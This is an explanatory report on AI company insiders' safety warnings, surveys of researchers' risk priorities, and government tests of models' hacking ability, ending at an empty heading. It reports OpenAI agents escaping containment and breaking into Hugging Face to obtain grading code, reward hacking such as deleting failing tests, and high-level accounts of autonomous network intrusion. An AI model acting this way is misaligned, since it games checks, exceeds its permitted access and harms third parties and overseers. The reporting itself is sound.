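# Safety concerns among researchers inside AI companies: cyberattack, disinformation and loss of control

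## Who is speaking, and how do we know what they say at work?

Since 2023, people who build advanced AI have warned publicly that their own products could do great harm through cyberattacks, mass deception, and AI that humans can no longer control. Some of them run AI companies, some resigned so they could speak, and many still work there. They use new models months before the public does, so their views deserve attention. But those views are also hard to interpret, because these people earn their living by building the technology they warn about.

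A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, refers to "a handful" of them on its page *Leading AI companies*. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) count five: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of the public warnings have come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

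### Who works there

Capabilities staff make models more capable and get the credit when a new model outperforms the last one. Safety staff look for dangers and try to reduce them, for instance by testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Policy staff deal with governments and draft the company's public positions. Executives raise money, decide what to release and answer to investors.

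Capabilities and safety work overlap. When OpenAI advertised for a researcher on agent safety, it wanted someone who would work closely with the capabilities and training teams, and it welcomed applicants with no background in safety. Job titles do little to distinguish the two, because many people at OpenAI and Anthropic are called "Member of Technical Staff", which can mean either kind of work.

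Safety staff are few. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Researchers of any kind may be a minority too. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%. These figures cover vacancies rather than existing staff, but "an Anthropic employee" in a headline could easily work in sales.

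Nearly everyone has money at stake. These companies pay staff partly in shares that employees own only after a set time (the shares "vest"). Guggenheim (July 2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as soon-to-be billionaires or decamillionaires. Markov, a former OpenAI employee who joined a court brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot if Musk won. The sums are larger for executives. Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at the trial about a $30 billion fortune.

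Other incentives depend on the job. A safety researcher who finds a serious danger has done the job well and may get more staff and computing time. A warning from someone who trains models is more surprising, and so probably more informative. But it can also be a boast, because only a very capable model could be that dangerous. Executives and policy staff also have reason to choose their words carefully, because what they say about danger affects what governments will require of their companies and their rivals.

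### The terms they use

Misuse means people using an AI system to do harm, such as a criminal using a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and then breaking in through it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A coding assistant is not aligned with its user if, instead of repairing a faulty program, it deletes the test that exposed the fault.

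Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Unlike misuse, it can cause harm that nobody intends. In a partial example from 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) got out of the closed environments meant to isolate them. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) recounts that some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Containment failed, but humans did not permanently lose the power to stop the agents.

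Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That is only a step toward recursive self-improvement, because writing code is a different skill from deciding which experiment is worth running. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 15 of them drew roughly this distinction, often expecting the choice of ideas to be harder to automate.

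Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when its output scores well on a test. For example, a model might write a program and get a reward if the program passes a set of automatic checks. Because the reward depends only on the score, the model also gets it when the program passes the checks without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. If a model writes out a plan to fool the checks, a person reading it can catch it. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that actually drives its behavior.

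P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives two examples. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Hinton's also covers catastrophes short of extinction and has no deadline. Neither is based on a record of past cases, so they are better read as measures of how worried each man is.

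### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders cannot sit in on meetings at these companies, so they rely on various documents and testimony. Each kind of source can be unreliable in a different way.

The largest **signed statement** is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. A signature shows that someone agreed with the wording, but reveals little about why. Not all the signers are researchers. The first-day list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes a recruiter, a content producer and a public-sector salesman. Of the 1,134 people who signed that day, 267 withheld their names, and some of them may have feared their employer. But Anthropic's chief executive signed too, so staff there ran little risk by signing and may even have felt some pressure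 to. There is no list of people who read the statement and declined to sign.

**Resignation posts** can be franker, but often they are not. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter that *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints in full. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example of such pressure, wrote warmly about his colleagues and mentioned a possible poetry degree. The letter shows that he was troubled but reveals almost nothing about what happened at Anthropic. People who leave often still have friends at the company, and sometimes shares in it, which gives them reasons to stay vague.

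A wish for attention pushes the other way. Sharma's post drew about a million views. A 2024 post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew over 100 million. Lichtenberg partly attributes the gap in views to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so view counts don't show whether a warning is true.

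People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, written the same week as Sharma's letter, says most people at these companies "remain bullish" about steering the technology safely. That may well be right, but the article cites no survey.

**Anonymous interviews with journalists** reveal things that nobody will say on the record. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described disputes over models the public has never seen. Some of the sources were outside the two companies, and readers cannot tell how senior the others were, which teams they belonged to or what they hoped the story would achieve. When an article reports that "many employees" hold a view, readers also cannot tell whether that means thirty people or a thousand. Such reporting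 gives good evidence that a dispute exists but little about how many people are on each side.

**Research interviews and surveys** have the advantage that researchers usually explain how they found participants. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers in 2025, and 25 agreed to talk. Seven of these worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. The team found some participants by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendation, which favors people who already take the idea seriously. Participants were anonymous by default and could review their quotations before publication, which gave them less to fear but also let them tone down what they had said. One author devised the categories for the answers, and Claude, an Anthropic product, sorted the answers for the charts, including those from staff at Anthropic and its rivals. A survey can reach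 many more people, but its answers are shallower and it also depends on who replies.

In the same interviews, lab researchers said that their companies regularly discuss runaway self-improvement and that leaders encourage these discussions. Academics, by contrast, described the subject as bad for a career, and one said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Fear of reprisal may still keep lab researchers from criticizing a particular decision or boss, but social pressure inside a lab may favor agreeing with the general claim that AI is dangerous.

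**Court exhibits** matter because people wrote them without expecting an audience. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, sued in 2024 over what he called a betrayal of OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The exhibits included Brockman's private journals and notes. In notes of a September 2017 call, co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggests wording for the organization's purpose: "mission is to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". ("Ex risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) So at least one founder was talking about existential risk in private years before ChatGPT.

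Extracts released in a lawsuit can mislead because lawyers choose them. The Next Web reported that Brockman had called his public commitment to the nonprofit "a lie". In the longer passage that OpenAI printed in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that the founders could not say they were committed, because if they formed a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". That reads as a reason not to make a promise. But OpenAI, the defendant, also chose its extracts, and even in its version Brockman concedes that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". The judge thought the entries suggested an intent to deceive. The jury did not settle the question because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to the headlines in Feedbagel's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*.

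**Official company documents** include risk reports and system cards, which describe the tests a company ran on a new model. They contain facts that outsiders could not gather, and an embarrassing admission is fairly strong evidence because the company had reason to leave it out. But lawyers and security staff edit these documents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as a "redacted version". Some cuts protect real secrets, but readers can't tell which ones.

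First accounts of an incident can also be wrong. OpenAI initially indicated that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Investigators from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents already had a way to cheat and that most of them were trying to get the source code of the grading software. NPR reported that independent researchers have found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

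The research that companies publish is also selective. The forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to measure labs' priorities by sorting their published work, but a commenter objects that labs keep most of their work on language model capabilities to themselves. If so, the count overstates the share of their research that goes to safety. The post's author adds, from personal acquaintance, that safety researchers at Google DeepMind find it harder than before to get resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay, but outsiders would otherwise struggle to learn about it.

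### Statement, belief and truth

Most of this evidence is directly about what staff say. Whether they believe it and whether it is true are separate questions, though public argument tends to confuse the three.

NPR reported Coxon's claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Nobody disputes that he wrote this. It is harder to establish whether his colleagues believe it. Three of them at Anthropic publicly backed his account, but all three work on safety and cannot speak for the people who train or sell the models. Even employees who sincerely believe AI could kill everyone may be mistaken, because that depends on how future systems behave and how well people can control them.

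People often misuse evidence about motives here. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that an organized network stage-managed the publicity around the resignation, yet grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Both can be true, since people often plan publicity for things they believe. Insincerity would not show that a warning is false either, because a company might exaggerate a real danger to make its product look powerful.

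Insiders' beliefs are some evidence of the truth, because insiders see models and test results that others don't. How strong that evidence is depends on how independently they reached their views. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. If so, some of the agreement inside the labs reflects who applied to work there. Colleagues also watch the same demonstrations and read the same internal messages, so a thousand who agree provide much less evidence than a thousand independent observers would. Tests and incidents that outsiders can examine are stronger evidence than insiders' beliefs. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read transcripts of what the agents did without having to judge anyone's sincerity. They could say less about the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, about which the company has released few details.

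## Which risks do AI researchers put first?

AI researchers in two surveys put misinformation and deliberate misuse near the top of their concerns, but these findings got much less attention than those on existential risk. In one survey, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the other, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both results can be right because the first survey asked what worried researchers most, while the second asked how likely they thought such an outcome was.

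### What researchers write when nobody prompts them

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and kept 4,260 responses. The paper came out in March 2026, but people answered between June 20 and July 22, 2024, before the escapes and break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

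The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was open-ended, and 3,718 respondents answered it. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted categories, which the team then refined and applied to the rest. They ended up with 51 categories and put each answer in up to three.

Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Here "misuse" means incorrect or inappropriate use of AI, while "malicious use" covers deliberate harm. Alignment and control got 4.0%, and existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%.

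No concern came close to a majority, so the ranking depends a lot on how the team categorized the answers. For example, they put an answer about "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands" under misuse, though it would fit at least as well under malicious use. Karanam, who describes doing most of the sorting in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant.

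Fears about very advanced AI are spread across five categories: existential risk, alignment, "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together they add up to 12.0%, more than any single category on the list. That is surely too high as a count of everyone whose main worry is AI that humans can't control, since one answer can count in two categories and some answers express little fear (one under "advanced AI" reads "I think the most interesting one is AGI"). But 3.4% is probably too low.

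The same researchers also chose from a ready-made list of ways AI could harm people's lives. They most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that members of the British public picked in a 2023 survey. Yet when the researchers wrote their own answers, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.2% mentioned security. The "malicious use" answers presumably include some worry about cybercrime, but a list also reminds people of concerns they wouldn't have thought to write down.

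O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%).

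### What they answer when asked for a probability

The higher figures come from an older survey, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered them $50 to take part, and received 2,778 responses.

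Nearly everyone answered a general question about how advanced AI would turn out for humanity in the long run. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated | Share who answered 10% or more |
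|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |

The median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the other three.

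Estimates were higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction by AI in general. That is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so part of the gap may be chance. Naming a specific cause may also have made extinction easier to imagine.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad. Of the 671 researchers asked about concerns over future AI risks, 55% said these concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

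In the survey, which is best known for its extinction numbers, a subset of 1,345 respondents also rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The most widespread concern was the spread of false information, which 86% called a "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The high level of concern about misinformation agrees quite well with the London survey.

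### How both results can be true

Imagine 1,000 researchers who take both surveys on the same afternoon. Suppose 34 of them name existential risk as their top worry, which is the London share, and 400 give extinction at least a 10% chance, which is near the bottom of the AI Impacts range. They might divide like this:

| | Gives extinction 10% or more | Gives extinction less than 10% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
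| Existential risk is the top worry | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Something else is the top worry | 370 | 596 | 966 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Researchers in this group can choose their main worry by likelihood or by severity without contradicting themselves. One of the 370 might think there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity at some point, but write about fake videos when asked for one worry because she is nearly certain they will distort the next election. One of the four in the top row might put the chance of extinction at only 2% and still find it the most frightening possibility, because nothing could be worse.

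If the two surveys reached similar people, we can draw a conclusion about real researchers from the invented numbers. Whatever numbers go in the inner cells, at most 34 of the 400 who give extinction a 10% chance can have named existential risk first, so more than nine in ten of them must worry more about something else. Using the more generous 12% total for all fears about advanced AI, the share would be at least seven in ten.

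That is a strange way to feel about a 10% chance of everyone dying. Perhaps it seems far off, since three of the four questions set no deadline. Some people may worry most about problems they think they can do something about. Or perhaps many researchers don't believe the number, and wrote 10% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. The last one matters most because, if it is right, the 38% to 51% figure shows how many researchers take the possibility seriously, but not how many are afraid.

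### Do the questions steer the answers?

Several researchers objected to the questions in the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

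Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair, but it doesn't explain the high numbers. Only the general question, of the four, included that assumption, and it got the lowest share, 38%, though having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered that number. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because the one question that gave a cause, loss of control, was still vague about what the AI would be able to do.

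Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers some other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Half the respondents also got questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried people choosing to take part can't fully explain the result.

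Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. People who first saw examples of other unlikely events gave much lower numbers. AI researchers are probably better with probabilities than that, but their exact percentages, such as 5%, still don't deserve much trust. The finding that a large minority wouldn't put the chance near zero is more reliable, since it held across four wordings of the question.

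The wording of the London question also influences the answers. It allows only "one thing", so second and third worries go unrecorded, however serious they are. O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% a "corrective" to the focus on long-term risks. The figure does correct the impression that researchers think mainly about extinction, but it can't show that they consider extinction unlikely, because nobody asked them that. Similarly, 93% of researchers don't put jobs first, but few people would conclude that they expect AI to have no effect on jobs.

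The results also depend on who replied, and most of the people contacted for each survey did not. AI Impacts got answers from 15%. AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, while the London paper gives 7.6%. The figures seem to differ because 7.6% is the share of invited people who started the questionnaire, while 4% is the share whose answers the team kept.

A survey at a Harvard debate is a more extreme example of how the choice of respondents can affect a result. The organizers asked the audience a nearly identical question about extinction. The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend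 an event about AI and extinction.

### What risk specialists said in late 2025

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), instead used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The 272 experts completed up to three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Because they work on AI's dangers, we should expect them to be worried.

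The experts each chose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of experts picked. Concentration of power got 23.5%, and disinformation and influence campaigns got 22.1%. Two risks tied at 21.6%: the loss of a shared sense of reality, and "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI that can do things like deceive people or copy itself.

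The top risk received only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the experts had picked at random. Weapons and cyberattacks share a single category, so the results don't show how many experts were thinking of hacking. Concern about false content is split between at least two categories, and might have ranked first if they had been combined.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming governments and companies take no new precautions, the average estimate was about 21% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" precautions, both fell to 12%. These figures aren't comparable with the AI Impacts ones, because a "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society, all of which fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists often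 give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

### Biological weapons, military use, power and jobs

None of the London survey's 51 categories is about biological weapons, though some respondents may have had them in mind when they wrote about bad actors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* is based partly on private conversations in which its journalists ask leaders of AI companies almost the same question as the London team: "What AI risk worries you most?" Nearly all of them name a deadly pathogen that someone makes with AI's help. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed an open letter warning of such weapons and calling for more safeguards.

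So much agreement is hard to interpret. Axios doesn't say how many leaders its journalists asked, and it calls the scenario plausible rather than likely. The leaders may agree because they know more, since their companies test whether models can help with this kind of work. They also talk to each other a lot. And this danger is a fairly comfortable one for a company to name, because the culprit is an outsider and the remedy is a well-guarded model of the kind the company sells. None of that makes the fear insincere, and other researchers share it when asked about it. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents felt substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

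The London researchers were much less keen on government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education. One of them listed "armed forces" with criminals and "profit-hungry corporations" as the users to fear. People worry more about surveillance when they see it on a list of risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents were seriously concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Neither survey gives separate results for staff at frontier companies on these issues.

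Concentrated power was the top worry of only 3.9% in the London survey, but it came second in the Delphi study. The gap may partly reflect the year between them and the different people involved, but each Delphi expert could also pick three risks. One Delphi expert argued that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". That makes concentrated power an awkward fear for staff at a frontier company, because their own employer may be gaining it. Most London respondents did think the technology industry has too big a role in setting AI research priorities.

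Jobs are the only topic here on which people in industry seem slightly more worried than academics. In the London survey, 9% of researchers at firms ranked jobs as their top concern, against 7% of the others. AI Impacts asked about a more drastic scenario, in which near-total automation leaves most people economically powerless, and 47% of respondents thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern.

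### Few of these people work at frontier companies

Of the London respondents, 77% work at universities or research organizations, and the rest work in government or at companies of all kinds. Karanam writes that the share who worry most about existential risk was about the same in industry and academia, and Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both. But "industry" includes researchers who, for example, improve fraud detection at banks, so these results are weak evidence about researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

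People in industry were also less likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. In samples the team looked up, industry researchers were 61% as common among people who replied as among those who didn't. In the Delphi study, nine of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. But the people closest to the most capable models are the few thousand who train and test them before release, and hardly any of them can be in these samples. These surveys therefore can't show whether that group is more or less worried than other researchers.

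## Why do they fear AI-assisted cyberattacks?

Staff at frontier AI companies fear AI-assisted cyberattacks because their own models have become good at breaking into computers and each break-in costs little. Several have explained their reasons under their own names, and outsiders have tested the models.

### How an attack works, and what AI changes

An attacker starts by finding a flaw, such as a programming mistake or an exposed password. A flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about is called a "zero-day", because they have had no days to fix it. The attacker uses the flaw to get in, often by writing an exploit, a small program that makes faulty software do something its makers never intended. The first machine they get into is rarely the one they want, so they spread through the network, collecting passwords and permissions until they control the machines that hold the money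 or secrets.

All of this used to take rare skills, and the people who had them chose targets worth their time. A small clinic with old software could be fairly safe because nobody skilled bothered to attack it. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks that protection is disappearing. As Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne expects more attacks "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find huge numbers of long-neglected weaknesses. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will change the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups much more than their goals.

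In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, according to Digital Today. A human expert might need 12 hours. AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. AISI's previous estimate, a doubling every eight months, would mean less than threefold growth. Newer models have since improved faster than projected.

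A company can't easily avoid this by declining to teach its models to hack. AISI thinks models increasingly gain the skill as a by-product of getting better at programming and at working alone for longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Finding a flaw in code is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it.

### What company staff say

In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that AI agents are now "capable of discovering and exploiting real-world software vulnerabilities", which could enable attacks at scale if companies don't add safeguards. She based this on CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests she described as part of "our evaluation work". But she called deliberately slowing AI a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure".

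Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher at Meta, put AI-powered cyberattacks first in a short list of risks that he called "real", and Praneet Rathi of Anthropic also named cybersecurity. Most of the 70 people who left comments wrote about the speed of progress or competition between companies and didn't mention hacking. But the statement they were commenting on was about pacing AI development, so we can't infer much from this about how many of them worry about cyberattacks.

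Anthropic's researchers had made a stronger claim when Claude Mythos Preview launched in April 2026. Anthropic said that July that they had shown at the launch that the model could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software without human help. AISI then tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had also finished it, so the ability wasn't limited to one company's model.

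### The December 2026 test

AISI published a much harder test on December 1, 2026, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, while Zero Energy had no planted way in and followed many recommended security practices. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems, and had to take over the research division's main administrator account.

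| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the oldest) | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do on its networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

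The low cost makes smaller targets worth attacking. Suppose a criminal expects to extort $2,000 from a small firm. Two weeks of an expert's time would cost more than that, so the attack wouldn't be worthwhile. At $168 per attempt, ten attempts cost $1,680, so the criminal makes a profit even if only one in ten works. However, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and warned in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results don't reflect public use.

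*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test's other conditions. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in defenses because they worked badly in a simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. An error in the router's setup also let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is therefore better evidence that models can spread through a network than that they can get into one from outside.

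The lack of defenders is probably the most important condition. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took more than 15 hours, which might have given an alert security team time to notice the intruder and shut it out. But Zero Energy also had no real users or forgotten old systems, both of which often make an attacker's work easier in real companies. AISI also thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

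In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warned that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organization. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

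### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find zero-day flaws in many well-protected, critical, real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

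In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. The next month it said the model had reached the threshold and it would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model got a perfect score on the public test ExploitBench and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating when it launched in November.

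OpenAI wrote the definition and judged whether its own models met it, so outside evidence is useful. AISI said its results support the rating for both models. Zero Energy fits the part of the definition about new attacks quite closely, because the models got a goal and no further instructions, although the target was a simulation. It is weaker evidence that the models can find zero-days in many real critical systems, and the unsolved "Elite" challenges suggest that GPT-6 Astra was still limited in this ability. But a model needs to meet only one part of the definition to count as Critical.

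### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages private and proves that a website or a signature is genuine. A flaw in it can be worse than a flaw in one program, because banks, governments and phone apps all rely on the same few methods.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had uncovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

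OpenAI and Anthropic also said that the findings were no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read the statement as a strong sign that cryptography in general is not about to collapse.

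The US government had sounded less calm three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) quotes a notice in which the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Yet in a separate notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both notices could be right, because state secrets must be protected for decades and a foreign government might spend heavily to read them, so a flaw could endanger them long before it affected online shopping.

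One objection is that the companies went looking for the danger they now warn about. They reply that testing gives defenders time to act, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good defense of looking for flaws in cryptography, since the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks, but it doesn't justify selling models that are good at breaking into computers.

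### Are the warnings advertising?

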